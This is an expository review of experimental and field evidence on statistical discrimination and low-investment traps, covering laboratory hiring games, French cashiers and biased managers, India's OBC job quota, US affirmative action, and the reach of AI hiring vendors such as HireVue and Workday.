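Every model of a low-investment trap assumes that people invest less when the return is lower. Laboratory experiments can test this directly because the researchers set the costs and payoffs and, unlike real employers, can see who invests. In most of these experiments, participants play employers, "green" workers and "purple" workers in a small labour market, usually for money. The colours mean nothing in themselves, so any gap in investment between the two groups must come from chance, the rules of the game or what people expect of one another.

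### One applicant at a time

*Experience-Based Discrimination* (Fryer, Goeree and Holt, 2005) turns Coate and Loury's model into a classroom game. The game can end with one colour of worker in a low-investment trap, but classes often end up treating both colours alike, according to *Statistical Discrimination*, a page about the game from the University of Virginia's Veconlab.

A more tightly controlled version gave the same result. In *Discrimination in the Labor Market* (2011), de Haan, Offerman and Sloof divided 144 University of Amsterdam students into twelve groups, each with four employers, four green workers and four purple workers. Each group played 50 periods, and participants earned €30 on average.

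In every period, each worker drew a cost of investing between 0 and 100 points and chose whether to pay it. Investing raised the chance of a high test result from 25% to 75%. A job was worth 150 points to a worker. An employer earned 60 points by hiring someone who had invested, lost 40 by hiring someone who hadn't, and got 20 for hiring nobody. With these payoffs, hiring high scorers of a colour makes sense if at least a third of that colour invests. There are two stable outcomes. If employers hire high scorers, the return to investing is 150 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 75 points, so about 75% of workers should invest. If employers never hire a colour, its return is zero and none of its workers should invest.

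In six of the twelve groups, each employer saw one applicant at a time. Both colours invested about 73% of the time, close to the good outcome. Employers in some groups slightly favoured one colour for a while, but the advantage shifted between the colours. De Haan and colleagues had expected this, because employers and workers both earn more in the good outcome, which makes it easier to coordinate on. They also report that Fryer and colleagues found hardly any systematic discrimination.

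These participants had no history of low expectations to overcome. The results therefore suggest that a trap is unlikely to form without such a history when each applicant is judged alone, but they provide little evidence about whether people could leave a trap that already existed.

*Experimenting with Affirmative Action* (Kidd, Carlin and Pot, 2008) tested Coate and Loury's model of affirmative action in the laboratory. In the model, affirmative action can end a negative stereotype, an outcome Kidd and colleagues call the benign equilibrium. It can also lead to a "patronising" equilibrium, where employers lower their standard for one group so far that its members have less reason to become qualified, and the stereotype survives. The theory gives no reason to expect one outcome over the other. The experiment reproduced most features of the benign equilibrium, but participants' behaviour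 departed from the patronising one.

Their participants played only workers, while a computer made the hiring decisions. Of the older experiments, this one is the closest to automated screening, although the computer only stood in for employers and the study did not examine reactions to a machine. *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab* (Dianat, Echenique and Yariv, 2021) reports that the workers invested more than the theory predicts. Workers did the same in several later experiments. This matters because a low-investment trap depends on people who stop investing when it is no longer worthwhile.

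### Two applicants for one job

The other six groups in Amsterdam played the same game, except that each employer saw a green and a purple worker together and could hire only one of them.

If employers toss a coin whenever both applicants score high, the two colours face the same return and about 55% of each should invest. This balance breaks if employers come to believe that green workers invest even very slightly more, because their best policy is then to choose the green worker in every tie. The green return rises to 75. A purple worker now gets the job only if the green applicant scores low, so once 75% of green workers invest, the purple return falls to 28. If only 28% of purple workers invest, a high purple score is no longer enough to justify hiring, and the purple return falls to zero.

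The results partly matched the prediction. The table covers the last 25 periods, and "disadvantaged" means the colour that employers in that group hired less often after a high score. The last row shows the return implied by the hiring rates.

| | One applicant: disadvantaged | One applicant: advantaged | Two applicants: disadvantaged | Two applicants: advantaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a job after a high score | 95% | 99.5% | 48% | 79% |
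| Chance of a job after a low score | 18% | 31% | 1% | 5% |
| Share who invested | 73% | 72% | 52% | 61% |
| Return to investment, in points | 58 | 51 | 35 | 56 |

When both applicants scored high, employers chose the advantaged worker 69% of the time and the disadvantaged one 19% of the time. In four of the six groups, the colour that invested less at the start had fallen behind by about period 10 and stayed behind until the experiment ended. In the fifth, purple workers started behind, raised their investment and overtook green by period 10. In the sixth, the advantage switched from one colour to the other after about 20 periods. Both reversals lasted until the end of the experiment.

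Employers' loyalty to their own group can't explain this, because the employers in Amsterdam had no colour, and which colour they favoured varied from one experimental group to another. *Discrimination* (Anderson, Fryer and Holt, 2005) describes such loyalty in children, who psychologists found give more money to their own group after being sorted into "red" and "blue", even when they know the sorting was random.

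The investment gap was smaller than the theory predicts. Disadvantaged workers' return on investing was about 37% lower than advantaged workers', but they invested only 15% less often. With a return of 35, about 35% of them should have invested, but 52% did. De Haan and colleagues suggest that some of them disliked being at a disadvantage and invested more in response.

The gap still gave employers a reason to prefer workers of the advantaged colour. At these investment rates, about 82% of high scorers from that colour had invested, compared with 76% from the other. Both figures are easily high enough to make hiring worthwhile, so an employer would pass over a high-scoring disadvantaged worker only if someone better was available. The result is a self-fulfilling preference between applicants, which is much milder than if nobody would hire the disadvantaged group.

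Discrimination stayed mild partly because 10 of the 24 employers showed no strong colour preference when both applicants scored high, which cost them about 10% of their earnings in those cases. The other 14 strongly preferred the advantaged colour in ties, but they usually hired a disadvantaged worker who scored higher than the competitor. De Haan and colleagues call this hidden discrimination, because an outsider could detect it only by watching many ties.

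They then added colour-blind employers to the model. When 42% of employers are colour-blind, the share they observed, hidden discrimination is an equilibrium in which 40% of disadvantaged workers invest. If the share drops below about 18%, hidden discrimination is no longer an equilibrium, and in the remaining discriminatory outcome all the other employers ignore workers of the disadvantaged colour.

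Four people set the hiring rules in each group, and some chose differently from the rest. This variation is the part of the experiment most relevant to shared screening. If all four had used one system that broke ties by predicted quality, none would have been colour-blind, whereas if that system had broken ties at random, all would have been, and nothing would have sustained the gap.

Whoever ran such a system might not want to change it, though. With these payoffs, an employer expects about 39 points per vacancy when only one colour invests and about 35 when both colours compete equally, because concentrating the jobs on one group gives its members more reason to train. De Haan and colleagues note that total earnings are also higher when only one colour invests, a conclusion they call perverse. In Coate and Loury's model, a group can leave the trap without making anyone else worse off,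 but here both the employers and the advantaged workers would lose.

### Starting a gap and trying to close it

Dianat and colleagues created a gap on purpose, then removed its cause to see what would happen. They ran 15 sessions at the University of California, Irvine, with 268 participants, who earned about $24 each.

Their game has no test, so the firm knows only the worker's colour. The worker decides whether to invest while the firm decides whether to hire. At the lower of the two investment costs, a worker who invests gains 200 tokens if hired and loses 400 if not, so investing is worthwhile only if the chance of being hired is at least two thirds. Hiring is worthwhile only if the chance that the worker invested is also at least two thirds. Everyone does best when workers invest and firms hire, but each side has to expect the other to do its part.

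For the first ten rounds, investing cost purple workers too much for them ever to profit from it. For the next ten, workers of both colours faced the same low cost. Firms then received a subsidy for hiring purple workers. The size and duration of the subsidy varied between sessions, and it ended before the last ten rounds.

| Subsidy for hiring a purple worker | Purple and green investment, unequal costs | Equal costs | Subsidy in force |
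|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, 10 rounds | 7% and 90% | 50% and 86% | 65% and 76% |
| 900 tokens, 10 rounds | 14% and 92% | 58% and 89% | 69% and 78% |
| 200 tokens, 20 rounds | 5% and 88% | 75% and 83% | 88% and 74% |

Equalising the costs greatly narrowed the gap but didn't close it. In the first two versions, purple workers still invested about 30 percentage points less than green workers, even though both groups now faced the same costs. In the third, the gap in investment was too small to be statistically reliable, but firms still hired purple workers less often. The original handicap therefore continued to have an effect after it was removed, which is the best laboratory evidence that a history of low investment can keep itself going.

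However, between half and three quarters of purple workers still invested in this stage, even though firms hired them only 52% to 63% of the time and an investment therefore lost money on average. Only 8 of the 67 purple workers never invested. If the game had lasted longer than ten rounds, workers of both colours might have ended up investing, or the purple workers might eventually have stopped investing because they were losing money.

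The subsidies nearly eliminated discrimination while they lasted, but the gap returned to roughly its earlier size once they ended. Even the 900-token subsidy, which made hiring purple workers profitable whether or not they had invested, had no lasting effect. The 20-round subsidy worked somewhat better, but purple and green workers still didn't end up equal.

Throughout the experiment, Dianat and colleagues asked firms how likely they thought each worker was to have invested. These beliefs barely changed when the subsidy began or ended. Firms thought purple workers reliable enough to hire with a subsidy but not without one, so the subsidy changed their hiring.

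The screens participants saw may help explain this. They showed each colour's average investment over all previous rounds, including the ten when purple workers had no reason to invest. Based on the figures in the table, the purple average on screen when the subsidy ended would have been about 41% in the first version, 47% in the second and 64% in the third, all below the two thirds that firms needed. Actual purple investment during the 20-round subsidy was 88%, so a firm that looked only at recent rounds would have had good reason to keep hiring. Long data histories cause the same problem for a retrained model. This explanation also fits the finding that the longest subsidy had the most lasting effect.

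Easier acceptance encourages investment in this game, because a worker who is sure of a job gains by investing, but in Coate and Loury's model it can discourage investment. Dianat and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Nick Feltovich, Lata Gangadharan and Michael Kidd, which had a design like that of Kidd and colleagues. Workers in it invested significantly more after affirmative action ended than while it was in force. Automated screening usually relies on some kind of test, so it is closer to that design than to a game in which firms learn nothing about the individual.

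### When an algorithm expects less

In an experiment reported in a 2026 draft from University College Dublin, Yang told 553 participants that a hiring algorithm estimated 50% of one group and 20% of the other to be top performers. The second group invested 17.7% more than the first, the opposite of what we would expect if low expectations simply discouraged people.

This looks like a direct refutation of the trap, but the hiring chances in the experiment show that it isn't.

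| | Favoured group | Disfavoured group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the job for a top performer | 100% | 70% |
| Chance of the job for anyone else | 30% | 0% |
| Gain from becoming a top performer | 70 percentage points | 70 percentage points |

The disfavoured group had a much worse chance of a job. If the algorithm's beliefs had been right, it would have hired 65% of the favoured group and 14% of the other. But becoming a top performer raised a person's chances by the same amount in both groups. Coate and Loury's model therefore predicts that people who care only about their average earnings would invest equally in either group. Yang's result shows how people respond to a disadvantage when the return to investing is the same, but the trap depends on how they respond to a lower return.

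People who dislike risk should, if anything, have shown the opposite pattern. Becoming a top performer turns a gamble into a certain job for someone in the favoured group, but gives someone in the disfavoured group only a 70% chance of the job. Suppose a person starts with 100, the job is worth another 100, paying the cost guarantees they become a top performer, and they value money by its square root (a standard model of moderate dislike of risk). They would pay up to about 74 in the favoured group and about 63 in the disfavoured one. Someone indifferent to risk would pay up to 70 in either.

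Yang also ran a version without the financial risk, and the disfavoured group's investment rose by 24%. So risk probably reduced these participants' investment in the original version, but something else raised it by more. Some may have wanted to prove the algorithm wrong. Others may have found it harder to accept no chance than a 30% chance, even though the gain from investing was the same.

A response of this size would not be enough to break the trap in the worked example, where 40% of applicants qualify under the strict rule and the employer has a reason to relax it only above 62.5%. Raising 40% by 17.7% gives 47%, and raising that by a further 24% gives 58%. The comparison is crude because the two settings are very different, but it suggests that people could escape by effort alone only if defiance were much stronger than Yang found, or if the share who qualify started much closer to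 the employer's threshold.

The experiment also left out the last step of the loop, because the algorithm's belief was fixed and could not respond to what participants did. A system that learned from them might have raised its estimate of the disfavoured group and improved that group's chances. To test whether low expectations can lock a group into low investment, an experimenter would have to give the groups different returns on investment, for instance by hiring the disfavoured group's top performers only 35% of the time, and then let the algorithm update on what people did.

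### Presentation and the decision to apply

Other experiments on AI assessment measure responses that are easy to confuse with investment. Jonas Goergen and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Assessment Changes Human Behavior* that people who think an AI is assessing them emphasise their analytical side and play down intuition and emotion. Describing oneself as analytical doesn't make anyone better at analysis, so this is closer to gaming than to investment, although it takes far less effort than most gaming. It could still matter for a low-investment trap, because if everybody describes themselves to the system in the same way, their answers carry less information about who is qualified, and the employer has to rely more on its belief about the group.

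People can also respond by deciding whether to apply. For *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (2024), Mallory Avery, Andreas Leibbrandt and Joseph Vecci ran field experiments on recruitment for technology jobs and found that AI assessment narrowed the gap between men and women in completing applications. The assessment changed who stayed in the applicant pool without changing the applicants' skills.

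Evidence on attitudes to AI evaluators is mixed. In an online experiment reported in *Aversion to hiring algorithms* (Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler, 2022), workers chose whether a human manager or an algorithm would decide between them and another worker, and they chose the manager more often. This preference about who decides doesn't show that they would work less under an algorithm, since a person can dislike an evaluator and still work hard to satisfy it.

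However, people's decisions about whether to apply can confirm an employer's belief without any change in investment. In the worked example, 80 of every 100 people in a group might be qualified, but many of those 80 might expect rejection and apply elsewhere, while all 20 unqualified people still apply. If more than about 58% of the qualified people stay away, fewer than 62.5% of the applicants are qualified, and the strict rule is better for the employer. An employer that counted its qualified applicants accurately would wrongly conclude that the group was underqualified. A study of applicants alone can't distinguish this from a low-investment trap, and the remedy is different, because the qualified people already exist and only need a reason to apply.

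### Small stakes and short horizons

Workers in these experiments risked little money by investing. An Amsterdam worker could lose at most €1 on one investment. In California, a worker who invested and wasn't hired lost $4, and only if that round was the one that counted for payment. A student who spends two years on a qualification that employers then ignore loses far more, and may have had to borrow the money. Disadvantaged workers in these games could therefore have kept investing partly because it cost them so little.

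Stakes can change behaviour even at this scale. Anderson and colleagues describe bargaining experiments by Sheryl Ball and Catherine Eckel in which students offered more chocolates to people whom the researchers had given a gold star. When the students divided $10 instead, the star made no significant difference. Results from small payments therefore don't automatically carry over to larger stakes, though bargaining over chocolate is too different from hiring to show that larger stakes always weaken discrimination.

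Participants also knew much more than applicants do. The Amsterdam workers could see how often employers had hired each colour, with and without investment, which is almost exactly the information needed to calculate the return on investing. Applicants facing an opaque screening system have to guess that return, and may guess too high or too low.

The time that real investment takes is the hardest thing to reproduce in a laboratory. Workers in the Amsterdam experiment drew a new cost every period and could switch from not investing to investing within minutes, with no gap in skills to make up. This allowed one group of purple workers to overtake green workers by period 10. A real group would need years of training to do the same, and during those years employers would still be judging it by people who had made their decisions under the old rule.

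## Field studies: evaluators' beliefs and people's responses

Outside the laboratory, researchers can study investments that take years, but they lose control over what people know and stand to gain. Most field studies also cover only one part of the loop between evaluators' beliefs and people's responses. Some test whether people do worse under an evaluator who expects little of them. Others test whether people study more or less after a selection rule changes.

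### Cashiers and their managers

*Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Glover, Pallais and Pariente, 2017) studied 204 newly hired cashiers at 34 stores of a French grocery chain. They had six-month contracts and, unlike their senior colleagues, could not ask for particular shifts. A computer program set their hours to match expected demand, so each cashier worked under different managers on different days and did not choose them. Minority cashiers worked with biased managers about as often as other cashiers did, and under similar conditions, so the pairing was close to random.

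Glover and colleagues measured the managers' bias with an implicit association test. The managers sorted French and North African names, mixed with words for good and bad employees, to the left or right of a screen as fast as they could. Researchers infer that someone associates North African names with words like "incompetent" if they sort faster when both go to the same side. By the usual thresholds, 66% of the managers had a moderate to severe bias against minorities and 9% had little or none. French law forbids asking workers about their ethnicity, so specialists classified the cashiers by name, and 28% had a first or last name of North African or sub-Saharan African origin.

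Biased managers might be worse at managing everyone, so Glover and colleagues took the change in minority cashiers' performance under a more biased manager and subtracted the change for other cashiers. The table shows the result for a manager whose bias is one standard deviation higher.

| Measure | Average for all cashiers | Effect of the manager's bias on minority cashiers |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | 1.6% of shifts | +1 percentage point |
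| Minutes worked beyond the schedule | About 0 | −3.3 |
| Items scanned per minute | 18.5 | −0.28 |
| Seconds between customers | 28.7 | +1.2 |

The effect on absence is large, and three absences were enough to put a cashier's job at risk. The other effects are small. Most of the lost minutes came from minority cashiers not staying on after their shifts. The lost minutes and absences together cost these cashiers about 2.5% of their pay. The true effects could be nearly twice as large, because a person's score on this kind of test varies a lot from one sitting to the next. The managers took the test 17 months after the shifts, on average, so minority cashiers' poor performance could have caused the bias. Glover and colleagues think this is unlikely, but they can't fully rule it out.

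Across all shifts, minority and majority cashiers performed about equally well. On days spent mostly under unbiased managers, minority cashiers served 9% more customers than majority cashiers. That figure is rough because such days made up only about a tenth of the data. Still, it suggests that the chain had been hiring minority cashiers who were better than their colleagues and getting only average work out of them. Glover and colleagues think the chain set a higher hiring standard for minorities because managers' bias lowered their output. Minority cashiers were three times as likely as majority cashiers to have more than a high school education (16% against 5%).

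A screening model trained on this chain's records would probably learn to predict that a minority applicant will do worse than a majority applicant with identical credentials, and in these stores the prediction would be accurate. A more lenient hiring rule wouldn't make it false, because the managers cause the shortfall after people are hired. The self-fulfilling prophecy works through how managers treat staff, but in the hiring data it would look like an ordinary difference between applicants.

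### Why the manager's attention matters

Glover and colleagues telephoned former cashiers to find out what biased managers did differently, and about half answered the survey. Minority cashiers did not report that biased managers disliked them or gave them worse registers or breaks. Biased managers were less likely to give them cleaning duties, the least popular task in the store.

Glover and colleagues conclude that biased managers mostly kept their distance from minority cashiers. Managers have to talk to cashiers to assign them cleaning or ask them to stay late. Minority cashiers were also slightly less likely to remember a biased manager, and cashiers in general scanned about 1.5 more items per minute under managers they later remembered. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect, because the difference in remembering was only 1.5 percentage points,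 at the edge of statistical significance, and memory is a crude measure of how much two people talked.

Less attention from managers could reduce effort in the way Coate and Loury's model describes. After six months, 30% to 40% of cashiers got a longer contract, and managers' opinions helped decide which ones. If the manager rarely comes past, hard work is less likely to be noticed and so has a lower return. But people may also slow down because nobody is watching, and the study can't separate these explanations.

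The study by Glover and colleagues also cannot detect a change in investment. A cashier has the same skills on Monday under one manager as on Tuesday under another, so comparing days measures only effort on the job. Glover and colleagues say that bias may have stopped minority cashiers from building skills, but that their study cannot assess this.

These effects depend on personal contact, which an automated screen lacks. A screening system usually makes its decision before a person starts the job, and it can't encourage a cashier or avoid talking to her. It can affect effort only through what applicants expect it to reward. The scheduling program, the only automated decision-maker in the French stores, didn't take the managers' attitudes into account.

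Contact matters again if an institution gives an applicant's score to the person who will supervise or teach them. A manager who hears that a new employee barely passed the screen might spend less time on them, and the employee might then do worse. The French results are a reason to worry about sharing scores this way. They are much less relevant to people the system rejects, because those people never meet a manager.

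### Teachers' expectations

Schools are the other setting where researchers have looked for this effect. In the best-known experiment, *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968), Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers that certain pupils, whom the researchers had picked at random, were about to make unusual progress. Some of the younger pupils on the list went on to gain more than their classmates.

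Without an experiment, it's hard to tell whether a teacher's expectation caused a student's result or merely predicted it, because teachers know their students. *Teacher Expectations Matter* (Papageorge, Gershenson and Kang, 2020) addresses this with a national American survey in which two teachers each gave their expectations for the same tenth-grade student. Where the teachers disagree, the student's ability can't explain the difference. The method still assumes that the more hopeful teacher didn't know something relevant that the other had missed.

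They found that a 10% increase in a teacher's expectation raised a student's chance of completing college by about 1.2%. That effect is notable given the years between tenth grade and the end of college, but it is much too small to make a badly wrong belief come true. Suppose that 80% of a group would succeed and a teacher expects only 40% to. If the estimate holds over such a large difference, which is a generous assumption, halving the expectation lowers the success rate by about 8%, so about 74% of the group still succeed.

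Michela Carlana's *Implicit Stereotypes* (2019) comes closer to studying investment. Carlana tested how strongly Italian maths teachers associated science with men. The gap between boys' and girls' maths scores grew more in classes whose teachers had stronger stereotypes. Girls in those classes also had less confidence in their maths and were more likely to choose a less demanding high school, which affects what they learn for years. The teachers were partly gatekeepers as well, because they recommended high schools to their pupils, but this influence, too, came through daily contact in a classroom.

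Lee Jussim and Kent Harber (2005) were more sceptical in *Teacher Expectations and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, a review of 35 years of research. They concluded that self-fulfilling prophecies do occur in classrooms but are usually small. A difference of one standard deviation in teachers' expectations typically changes pupils' results by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, and the effects tend to fade rather than accumulate. Expectations predict results mainly because they are accurate. However, Jussim and Harber thought the effects might be much larger for pupils from stigmatised groups, which is the case that matters most here.

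Effects of this size wouldn't normally sustain a gap. If teachers' expectations for two equally able groups of pupils are one standard deviation apart, an effect of 0.2 puts the groups' results 0.2 standard deviations apart. If the next teachers base their expectations on those results, the gap in results falls to 0.04, and it keeps shrinking. A wrong belief can survive only if, over some range, a gap in expectations produces a gap in results at least as large.

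Averages can hide such a range, though. In the worked example, a change in the employer's belief has a large effect if it crosses the employer's threshold and no effect otherwise. A researcher who compared only employers below the threshold might wrongly conclude that beliefs are harmless. A gatekeeper with a sharp cutoff is more likely to produce such a jump than a teacher who is a little more or less encouraging.

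### A job quota in India

An automated screen can influence investment only through its rule, so studies of changed rules are more relevant to it than studies of managers or teachers. Most of the rule changes studied are affirmative action policies. These policies alter the return to investment for one group and leave it roughly unchanged for others, so researchers can compare the groups. As the worked example showed, easier access can raise or lower that return.

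In 1993 India's federal government reserved 27% of its jobs for Other Backward Classes (OBCs), a set of castes that are better off than the most disadvantaged groups but poorer than the upper castes. *Does Affirmative Action Incentivize Schooling?* (Khanna, 2020) used a national survey from 2000 to measure how the quota affected schooling. Most people who were already 18 when the quota began had finished school, so they couldn't get more schooling in response, but younger people could. Khanna therefore compared the difference in schooling between older and younger OBCs with the same difference in groups the quota didn't cover.

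The quota added about 0.8 years of schooling for young OBCs. Older OBCs had been about 1.2 years behind the comparison group, so the quota closed roughly two thirds of the gap. The estimate ranges from about 0.6 to 1.2 years across different comparison groups and samples. The effect was larger for people who were younger when the quota began, as one would expect if it came from decisions to stay in school. Khanna ran the same test on people who were all too old to respond and found almost no difference (0.06 years).

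Some of the gain may have had other causes. The government was also spending heavily on schools in the early 1990s, although the estimate was about the same in states where one large programme had spent less. If the quota discouraged upper-caste students, the gap would have narrowed even if OBCs got no more schooling. Khanna acknowledges that the main comparison can't rule this out.

A separate test looked at the state of Haryana, which ranked its castes on an "index of backwardness" and gave benefits to those that scored more than half of the maximum. Students from castes just above the line got about 1.2 more years of schooling than those from castes just below it. Castes on either side of the line are similar in most other ways, so this comparison is stronger evidence of cause and effect, but it covers only one state.

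Schooling probably rose partly because of how the quota was designed. India's Supreme Court had barred the government from relaxing educational qualifications for reserved groups. An OBC applicant for a clerk's job still had to have finished middle or secondary school, so the quota improved job prospects only for people who had stayed in school that long. If the government had hired people without the qualification, it could have raised OBC employment while weakening the incentive to stay in school.

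Khanna also compared states that reserved different shares of places. As the reserved share rose, schooling rose by less and less, which suggests that a very large quota could reduce schooling. One reason is that government jobs require different levels of schooling. If many low-level jobs open up, a student who would have finished high school may leave after middle school to take one.

India's government is also the closest example in these studies to a dominant gatekeeper. In 2000, federal and state employers together had only 2.5% of all jobs but 60% of those in the formal sector, which offered regular pay and security. For students who hoped for such a job, a change in the government's rules affected most of the market. This probably explains how a quota that covered a small share of total employment could affect decisions across the country. Uniform national rules can therefore change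 how much people invest years before they apply, and in this case they increased investment.

Cassan (2019), in *Affirmative action, education and gender*, similarly found that India's policies for the Scheduled Castes, a more disadvantaged group, raised educational attainment, mainly literacy and secondary schooling. According to Khanna, only men benefited. Two people from the same caste can respond differently to the same rule if one has less chance of using the qualification.

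Years of schooling are an imperfect measure of investment. A student who stays on to get a certificate but learns little meets the job's requirements without becoming much better at the work, which is closer to gaming than to investment. Khanna's results can't show how much of the extra schooling was like this.

### Admissions and a contest between pupils

In 2003 the US Supreme Court allowed universities to consider race in admissions, which reinstated affirmative action in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, where a lower court had banned it. *Affirmative Action and Precollege Human Capital* (Akhtari, Bau and Laliberté, 2024) used national data on the SAT, a college entrance exam, and found positive effects for both White and minority students. The study also found, using Texas school records, that racial gaps in grades, attendance and college applications narrowed.

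Attendance and grades are fairly good signs of real investment. Students can decide to compete by submitting an application without gaining any new skill. A higher SAT score could reflect better knowledge or more practice at the test. Minority students' gains were concentrated in the top half of the test-score distribution, where, according to Akhtari and colleagues, the policy increased the return on investing most. This pattern is harder to explain by a general rise in morale, since encouragement alone would presumably have affected weaker students too.

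Cotton, Hickman and Price (2022), in *Affirmative action and human capital investment*, tested the idea with a randomised experiment. They paid pupils according to their rank in a maths exam and tracked how much each pupil studied on a maths website beforehand. The pupils came from two neighbouring grades, and the younger ones were at a disadvantage because they had had a year's less teaching. In one version of the contest, everyone competed for the same prizes. In the other, the younger pupils had a proportional share of the prizes reserved for them and competed only with each other.

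Most of the younger pupils studied more and did better in the exam when they had their own prizes, but the strongest did worse. A companion paper, *Affirmative Action, Shifting Competition, and Human Capital Accumulation* (Cotton, Hickman and Price, 2020), explains why a quota should have both effects. Pupils who are far behind their competitors gain little from studying, because they will probably lose anyway. The quota removes some of those competitors, so they have more reason to study. But the best of the younger pupils no longer face the rivals who made them work hard, so they can win a good prize with less work.

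As an invented example, suppose studying raises an average younger pupil's chance of a good prize from 10% to 20% in the open contest, and from 35% to 65% with the quota. The quota then triples that pupil's return to studying, from 10 percentage points to 30. Suppose studying raises the strongest younger pupil's chance from 60% to 90% in the open contest, and from 90% to 99% with the quota. The quota then cuts that pupil's return from 30 points to 9, even though it raises their chance of winning.

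Strong students gained most in Texas, but the strongest pupils lost ground in the contest, probably because extra effort could change the outcome for different groups of students in the two settings. Selective universities admit students from high in the distribution, so only good students were close enough to admission for the Texas policy to matter to them. The contest offered prizes of many sizes, so an average pupil could hope to win a better one by studying.

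In all these studies, easier access raised investment for most of the people it was meant to help. It lowered effort only among people who could already expect to succeed, as the theory predicts. This pattern also fits Yang's laboratory finding that a disfavoured group invested no less when its return was the same as everyone else's. People seem to respond more to what they can gain from effort than to how favourably a system treats them overall.

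These rules were also unusually well known. India's job quota drew extensive newspaper coverage and large protests, and the American ruling was national news. The pupils in the contest knew the prizes before they started. Applicants can't respond in the same way to a vendor's cutoff they have never heard of, although borrowers who can check their own credit records may be better able to respond. The estimates are therefore probably closer to the maximum effect of changing an AI screening rule than to the typical effect.

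These studies also measure only whether people respond, not whether an employer then comes to expect more of the group and so changes its hiring rule. The Indian government, for example, hired OBCs because the law required it to, and would have kept hiring them whatever it thought of their abilities.

### Has anyone found a labour market in a trap?

To establish that a real labour market is in a low-investment trap, a researcher has to show that the same people, with the same abilities and costs, could have settled at a better outcome. This is possible in theory, even in the competitive labour market that Moro and Norman (2003) model, but data from a real market show only the outcome that occurred.

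The worked example shows how serious this problem is. Suppose researchers study an employer that uses the strict rule and find that 40% of applicants are qualified. Either set of investment costs in the table would produce this result. In the first, costs are spread evenly, as before. In the second, more people have costs so high that they wouldn't train under either rule.

| Per 100 applicants | Costs spread evenly | More people with high costs |
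|---|---|---|
| Qualified under the strict rule | 40 | 40 |
| Passes, unclear results and fails under the strict rule | 16, 36 and 48 | 16, 36 and 48 |
| Qualified under the lenient rule | 80 | 55 |
| Employer's gain or loss from then accepting all unclear results | +28 | −12 |
| Is the strict outcome a trap? | Yes | No |

Under the strict rule, the two markets produce identical records, even if the researchers can see who is qualified. The markets differ only in how many people would train if the return were 80 instead of 40, and nobody has ever faced a return of 80. A lasting change to the lenient rule would pay for itself in the first market, but in the second the employer would lose money for as long as the policy lasted.

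*The Effect Of Statistical Discrimination On Black-White Wage Inequality* (Moro, 2003) made the most direct attempt to get around this, using American data. Economists usually fit a model by finding the parameters whose predictions best match the data, but this fails when a single set of parameters predicts several possible outcomes. Moro's method estimates the parameters together with the equilibrium that employers and workers had settled on. Researchers can then use the parameters to calculate which other equilibria the same economy could have had and compare them with the actual one.

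The wage gap between Black and White workers narrowed between 1965 and 1995. Moro found that a move to a less discriminatory equilibrium, in which employers and Black workers expected more of each other, could not account for the decline. In the model, this means that something more basic must have changed, such as the cost of acquiring skills or how well employers could judge them.

This is evidence against the popular hope that large gaps can close quickly once expectations shift. But it concerns the change in inequality, not its level. A group could remain in a poor equilibrium for thirty years while the gap narrowed because its schools improved. The result also depends on the model, because any such estimate must assume how people would behave under returns they never faced. A researcher who makes the wrong assumption about costs could find a trap that doesn't exist or miss one that does.

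Comparing two groups can show how one would respond to the other's return only if investing is equally hard for both, which is often in dispute. If one group faces a return of 80 and 80% of its members qualify, the group at 40% might do the same with that return. But Black students in underfunded schools may have to work harder to reach the same level of skill, in which case a lower level of investment could be their group's only equilibrium. Changing employers' beliefs would then not be enough, but better schools might be.

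A model in which all discrimination comes from beliefs will attribute the whole wage gap to employers' beliefs, even if some employers dislike the group. *Statistical Discrimination and the Distribution of Wages* describes which wage patterns beliefs alone could produce, and treats any other pattern as a sign of dislike. US census and survey data suggested that dislike was part of the discrimination against Black workers. If so, some of the wage gap would remain even if every employer had a high and accurate opinion of Black workers' skills.

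A temporary change in the rules would provide better evidence. If a group is in a trap and a policy raises its investment for long enough, investment should stay higher after the policy ends, because employers would then have their own reasons to keep the new rule. If the group has only one equilibrium, investment should fall back. India's quota can't provide this test while it remains in force.

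The American admissions ruling comes closer, because affirmative action in the three states was in use, then banned, then allowed again. If the first period had moved minority students to a better, self-sustaining equilibrium, ending the ban should have made little difference. Instead, their grades and attendance improved relative to those of other students. This suggests that they were responding to the incentives at the time, and that earlier affirmative action had not by itself produced a lasting change. The inference is loose, because universities know much more about applicants than employers do in Coate and Loury's model, and the ban might have lasted long enough to undo an earlier improvement.

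## Records of AI hiring systems in use

Few outsiders have seen the records of an AI hiring system in use. The records that have become public are mainly relevant to the first of the three claims, that shared systems reject the same people. They offer much less evidence on whether anyone trains less as a result.

### How much of the market one vendor screens

In the worked example, a gatekeeper's pessimistic beliefs become self-fulfilling only if it screens for at least about 44% of the jobs. Some widely quoted figures about AI hiring are higher, but they don't measure one vendor's share of jobs.

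The best-known figure is that over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) takes it from a 2021 report by Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture. Smith's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with three of that paper's authors, credits it to the World Economic Forum. The figure covers all vendors together, and an employer that screens one type of job this way counts as much as one that screens every job. It may also include filters as simple as a required degree.

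Bommasani and colleagues report that by May 2023 over 60% of the Fortune 100 (the hundred largest US companies by revenue) and eight of the ten largest federal agencies used HireVue, which sells video interviews and assessments. These figures are more than three years old, and a client may use the product for only some of its vacancies. Employers who spoke to the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, for its *How are employers automating their recruitment processes* bought tools for particular kinds of recruitment, mainly jobs with many applicants and early-career roles.

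Workday's software handles job applications for many large employers, and the company has more than 11,500 client organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday told the court in a lawsuit over its AI features that 112 of the employers named in applicants' declarations had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 had not. Those employers aren't a random sample, and the count is Workday's own, but it suggests that an employer can use a vendor's hiring platform without using its AI to judge applicants.

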